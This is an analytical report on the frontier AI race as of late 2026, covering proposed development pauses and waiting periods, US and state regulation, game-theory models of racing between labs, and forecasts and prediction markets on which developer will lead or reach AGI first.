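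The evaluators were supposed to have the same access as employees. The companies are giving them less, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Their independence is also questionable. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Evaluators can check whether a company follows its own rules, report incidents and examine a model during training, but none of these duties would let them stop a training run.

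In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to turn some of these promises into law. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train or use a new frontier model, and regulators to be able to block them from doing so. He rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Amodei's most direct attempt to slow automated research is a waiting period. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

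Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 14 weeks, and a 90-day wait lengthens it to almost 25. If better AI later cut the building time to two weeks, the developer could produce 26 models a year with no wait, but only three or four with a 90-day wait. The slowdown would be smaller than this because the developer could keep using its older models during the wait. Even so, the rule would slow the developer only a little while people do most of the research, and a great deal once AI does it.

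The law's details could change the order of the developers. Anthropic's rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law used the same test, the leader would have to wait but rivals still catching up would not, so its lead would shrink.

An earlier Anthropic proposal would regulate only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A newcomer with a method that needs little compute would be exempt, even if it was about to take the lead.

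Anthropic has also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This makes sense for a company that fears a less careful rival, but it removes the obligation to pause in a close race like the one that developed later that year. Anthropic could therefore choose to end its current delay.

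OpenAI wants common limits too. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of their September pause as a reason for shared rules. Any such agreement carries a legal risk, because competition authorities may object when rivals agree to hold back their products. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk.

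### Governments and the opponents of a slowdown

The White House accord of 29 September commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

The laws in force mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't let the state halt a training run. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for that law and keeps another for its own use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. The developer would lose customers, but the order wouldn't prevent it from using the model at home.

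President Trump opposes a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His opposition makes a binding law difficult to pass even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. They will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding his veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so supporters would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, even if every Democrat agreed. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as tighter security for model weights, have a better chance.

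China is suspicious as well. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's first essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. The agreement could help them manage an emergency, but it doesn't restrict what their companies train.

Some American critics see pacing as a way to protect the leaders. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would create a cartel, because only rich, established companies could afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, objects that Amodei gives officials the power to shut down AI without explaining who would control the officials. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, although Meta delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

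The cartel argument has some merit, because a common pause would preserve the current ranking of developers, which suits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Meta or xAI. Exempting small developers would only partly answer this argument, since a company trying to catch up would lose the exemption once it began spending at frontier scale.

Others think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If Congress passed it and other countries did the same, perhaps no developer would reach transformative AI.

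### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal model of why developers might not slow down. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so more caution makes a team slower. The winning team's s is the probability that its AI is safe.

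A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ. The follower then expects to gain about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses:

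s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's AI has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises this to 60 per cent, and a lead as large as the enmity level allows complete safety. The leader wins in every case, but it has to take more risk when its lead is small. Anthropic's revised pausing rule is based on the similar idea that a large lead is what makes caution feasible.

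Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own skill or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both skill levels, the average lead is one-third, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent.

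This seems to count against OpenAI's proposal to publish shared measures of progress. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and information may help developers that can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

### Three developers and a prize

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster developers move when they compete than they would under a common rule. His model covers the period from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. Each devotes a fixed 5 per cent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

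Going slower gives safety research more time to produce knowledge that protects later, more powerful systems, but it also means living longer with dangerous systems that already exist. Gan chooses numbers that make the first effect larger, so delay reduces the total danger.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers would destroy the value of all of them. If they avoid one, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Each month's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by about 1.08. A developer that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it.

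Gan's first proposition compares how much safety a month of delay must buy before developers will accept it. Under a common rule, they accept it if it reduces the total hazard by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A developer in a race demands much more:

required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5. The required reduction is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what a common rule requires. The first term is three times r because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second term comes from the chance to take the prize from someone else.

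The second proposition is that more competitors make each developer race harder. With Gan's numbers, two developers would each put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research, three would each put in 50 per cent, and four would each put in as much as they could.

Third, if every developer published all its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Open-weight releases don't meet this condition, because developers keep some methods private and publish others late.

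The table gives the main results. We calculated the times in the last row from Gan's formulas.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
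| One developer slows to 10% and the others respond | 10% and 46% | 28 and 18 months | 68% |

The developer that slows alone finishes almost ten months after its rivals. Its chance of the prize falls from 33 to about 19 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe falls by only seven percentage points. On these numbers, a long pause is a large sacrifice for a small gain in safety, but a six-week delay like Anthropic's would reduce the developer's chance of the prize only to about 31 per cent.

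Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race, because it leaves every developer free to choose its own speed. Audits could still make developers safer. If audits led all three developers to spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the developers didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder.

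Developers rush partly because they are competing for the prize and partly because they don't count all the danger that their speed adds. If Gan removes the competition first, 91 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule disappears. If he first makes each developer count all the danger that its speed adds, removing the competition then accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference.

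The model leaves out much that would affect a real decision to slow down. Its developers choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't speed up after seeing a rival pause. They earn nothing from customers in the meantime, which is unrealistic for OpenAI and Anthropic. The model also has no foreign competitors and no public benefit from having better medicines sooner. These omissions make a rule that cuts capability research to 0.06 per cent of compute look much better than it would in reality.

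The numbers are also assumptions. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month period from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the reward for speed so that developers would spend half their compute on capability research. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a common rule still reduces the danger to about 4 per cent, but developers lose much less by racing. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no reward for speed produces the race Gan assumes. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates cover more than a race at full speed, so Gan expects the right figure for his model to be higher. But a developer that believed them would have far less reason to accept a long pause.

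## Forecasts that name a winner, and how earlier ones fared

Far more people forecast when AGI will arrive than who will build it. By October 2026, about 1,900 people had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first general AI system would arrive, but only 98 had answered one about who would build it. Anyone who names a winner has to decide which advantages matter and how much, and a small change in those weights can change the winner.

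### FutureSearch's ranking

At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* predicted which of five developers would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. The author, who had spent years making forecasts at Google, ranked the developers from 1 (best) to 5 on five factors, mostly by their position at the time.

| Developer | Model quality | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average |
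|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

The author considered the top three effectively tied on model quality. Google came first on data because of Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and first on compute because it designs its own chips and doesn't depend on anyone else's cloud. xAI came second on compute because its Colossus data centre might let it overtake Google in training large models.

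Anthropic came last on data and compute. It came first on talent, because the author thought it had the strongest mission and had lost the fewest people, and first on research automation, because Claude Code was already making its staff more productive. OpenAI would have led on talent if fewer people had left. The author found Google's low rank on automation odd, given its long history of excellent programming tools.

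Google had the best average, but the author picked Anthropic to win, with Google and OpenAI perhaps tied for second, because they thought talent and automation mattered more than the other factors. FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, and the author likewise expected the winner to be whoever built the best feedback loop between AI and AI research.

The author didn't give any weights, but we can work out what they would have to be. Suppose that talent and automation each count *w* times as much as each of the other factors. The weighted ranks then add up to:

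Anthropic: 11 + 2w

Google: 4 + 6w

OpenAI: 10 + 4w

The lowest total wins, so Anthropic passes Google once *w* is above 1.75. If *w* is 3, Anthropic's total is 17 and the other two have 22 each, which is the order the author chose. Each of the five developers ranks the same for talent as for automation, so giving extra weight to both counts the same ranking twice.

Other reasonable changes also alter the result. The author argued that Anthropic's success with so little data was strong evidence that data matters less than people think. If we leave data out, Anthropic wins even with equal weights, 2.0 to Google's 2.25.

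The compute column is doubtful too. If we rank the developers' compute by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 instead, OpenAI moves up to first, Google drops to second and Anthropic rises to third. All three then average 2.2.

### How the pick looks in December

Anthropic has been a good choice so far this year. In the latest rankings, Anthropic was about level with OpenAI on the ECI and ahead on Artificial Analysis's index, but OpenAI led on SemiAnalysis's tasks and Google led on Arena.

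FutureSearch's forecast was about quality "broadly construed", which doesn't specify how to combine these results. Users' opinions don't settle the question either. In *AI #197*, thezvi considers Astra intelligent but less useful than its predecessors in many ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model.

FutureSearch was right to put xAI and Meta outside the top three, but its forecast was less accurate on compute. It thought that OpenAI and Anthropic could at best avoid falling further behind while they used other companies' chips. Anthropic, which it ranked last on compute, then rented all of the first large data centre built by xAI, which it ranked second.

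The forecast deserves only modest credit for its choice of winner. The author already ranked Anthropic first on model quality, so anyone who assumed nothing would change would have made the same choice. The author also gave no probability, so we can't tell how confident they were.

### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets do provide probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60 per cent chance (HR NEWS, 2026, *Betting on the Ballot*). The prices can be systematically wrong. HR NEWS cites a watchdog group's study of 645 American primary elections, which found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30 per cent more often than prices on the betting site Kalshi implied. This is a single study by an advocacy group, but traders could overrate favourites in the AI race as well.

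Prices also mean little when hardly anyone trades. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* shows prices from late July 2026, apparently copied from Polymarket, another betting site. People had traded only $194 worth of contracts on OpenAI. Some contracts for unnamed companies were priced at 50 cents although nobody had traded them.

The table compares three bets on the best model with a forecast of who will develop AGI first. The October odds and the Kalshi price come from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, with the Kalshi price taken from its *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The AGI forecast comes from the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which resolved to no.

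| Question | What decides it | Odds | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in October (Polymarket) | Probably first place on Arena | Google 70%, Anthropic 23%, Meta 3.5%, OpenAI under 1% | 13 October 2026 | – |
| Best model at the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | First place on Arena | Google 12%, OpenAI 9%, xAI 3%, DeepSeek 2% | Late July 2026 | About $1,400 traded on Google |
| Best coding model at the end of 2026 (Kalshi) | First place on LiveBench's coding average | Anthropic nearly 60% | 27 August 2026 | – |
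| First to develop AGI (Metaculus) | Developing AGI before anyone else | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% | June 2026 | 78 forecasters |

The July odds gave Anthropic most of the probability. *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, from the gambling trade site OnlineCasinoReports, also describes traders as overwhelmingly backing the company that month. Contrary to their expectations, Google led Arena in November, though it could still lose first place before 31 December.

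Which company wins a prediction market on the best AI model can depend on the contract's exact rules. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* lists alphabetical order as the final tie-break, so Google would beat xAI if they were otherwise tied. For the equivalent 2025 contract, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* specifies Arena's default setting, "style control on". This setting adjusts the scores for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate, so turning it off could change which bets pay out.

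Polymarket's October odds show how far a model's popularity can differ from its measured ability. According to 商傳媒, traders on 13 October gave OpenAI less than a 1 per cent chance of having the month's best model. Ten days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was joint first on the ECI. The traders weren't necessarily wrong, because if the October contract used Arena, as Polymarket's year-end contracts do, they were predicting which answers voters would prefer.

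Kalshi settles its coding contract by test scores instead of votes. The company with the highest LiveBench coding average at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December wins, and later corrections don't count. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's best model. Traders put Anthropic's chances at nearly 60 per cent, but a panel of eight gave Anthropic a median chance of 35 per cent and OpenAI 36.7 per cent. Seven of the eight thought the result would depend most on whether OpenAI released a new model in its Codex series for programming.

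商傳媒 also reports that the software company Abacus.AI ranked fifth on that test with an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which suggests that a company could top the leaderboard without training its own frontier model. Kalshi offered no contract on Abacus.AI, and all nine existing contracts would pay nothing if an unlisted company won.

### Betting on AGI

A leaderboard always has a winner, even if every model on it is far from AGI. It covers only models that outsiders can use, and a bet on it depends on the standings at one moment. A company could therefore be in first place every time such a bet is settled and still not be first to AGI, or it could build AGI without ever appearing on the leaderboard.

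Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) stays open until the end of 2075. Early on, its 61 forecasters together gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6 per cent chance, OpenAI 21.2 and Anthropic 18.2. By June 2026 Anthropic had gained about eight percentage points and moved into second place, while Alphabet and OpenAI had hardly moved. Some of the change may come from the 17 forecasters who had joined by then.

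Alphabet was the favourite on Metaculus in June, but in July Anthropic was the favourite to have the year's best model. These views are compatible because Alphabet's chips and profits should still be an advantage years from now, while a lead in models may last only a few weeks.

In October, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the first AGI would come from a for-profit company at 87 per cent, and from a government project at 11 per cent. Their median date for the start of an American-style "Manhattan/Apollo project" for AGI was February 2028, so they evidently think such a project could begin within a few years but not be the first to succeed.

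The play-money betting site Manifold has a more detailed rule. In its market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner must build human-level AGI and be the first to reveal it publicly, with a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. Government laboratories count as governments, but a private company that does most of the work counts as a company even if the government funds it. OpenBrain in *AI 2027* would therefore win as a company, despite the President's help.

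Of the four fictional companies in the earlier timeline, Cedar would probably win this bet, because Alder and Birch kept their earlier systems from the public.

Other contracts depend on what a company announces. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of announcing AGI the following year, while two Manifold markets favoured Google DeepMind to develop it first. A bet on an announcement could easily turn into an argument about wording, such as whether Greg Brockman's remark that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment of AGI counts as one.

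### Anthropic's warning to latecomers

The best-known earlier prediction about the race comes from Anthropic's investor documents, which TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It also said these models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a $4.1 billion valuation, according to AIwire (2023), so it had an obvious reason to tell investors that they had to act soon. VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, industrial capture is nigh* linked the fundraising to fears that a handful of companies and individuals would control the field.

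The prediction can't be fully judged yet, because the "subsequent cycles" are only beginning. If Anthropic meant that one company would pull away, the prediction looks unlikely to come true, and Anthropic's own history is evidence against it. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when it wrote the documents, but its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 less than a year after TechCrunch published them.

The prediction looks better if Anthropic meant that a small group would leave everyone else behind. Meta and xAI have spent billions of dollars without catching up, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 was still behind the leaders in June.

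Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to fit into this version. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that it scored 55 in October, apparently on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are, but a company too far behind to catch up shouldn't score this close to the top on any broad test.

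Anthropic also underestimated how much compute the leaders would use. Future Timeline's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, which reproduces part of TechCrunch's report, says Anthropic planned to train a frontier model with about 10^25 FLOP. TechCrunch described this as several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day, but by outside estimates GPT-4 had already used about twice as much. In 2026 DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with roughly 10^25 FLOP and let anyone download the model.

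### Favourites that didn't last

Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* describes three successive favourites between the autumn of 2025 and the following spring. OpenAI looked unstoppable in the autumn because ChatGPT had come first. Google then became the company to beat, with better models and plenty of cash. By spring, the favourite was Anthropic, whose coding agent had become hugely popular and whose revenue from businesses had passed OpenAI's. Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and quickly narrowed the gap in coding.

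The companies were not much better at predicting their own business. According to Axios, Anthropic reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets for revenue and users. Some large customers responded by avoiding long commitments to any one model. An investor in both companies thought it would be worse if one lab dominated, partly because businesses and governments need to compare suppliers.

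Judgements about AGI have gone out of date just as quickly. In March 2026 Exame (2026) found no consensus on who was closest, but reported that many analysts gave Google DeepMind a slight edge. They pointed to its score of about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles. By October forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, the version Google had used, to reach 96.5 per cent before 2027. Exame also said that people more often named Anthropic as the leader in safe AGI than in powerful AGI, but eight months later Anthropic held the record on the ECI.

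These reversals happen partly because the companies release models so often. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* suggested that Google might finally have caught up. Twelve days later, Anthropic released the model that overtook Gemini 4 Carbon.

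Commentators can disagree about which companies are still in the race even when the models hardly change. On 26 November Parekh called it a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, while on 4 December Pejic saw Anthropic and Google as the two contenders.

Parekh compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest models and businesses. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion, while their best public models had the same list price. Pejic focused more on who could pay for the next models. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, and Google could draw on its own chips, cloud business and billions of users. A company with enough money to recover from falling behind for a while would therefore do better on Pejic's measures than on Parekh's, which favour current strength.
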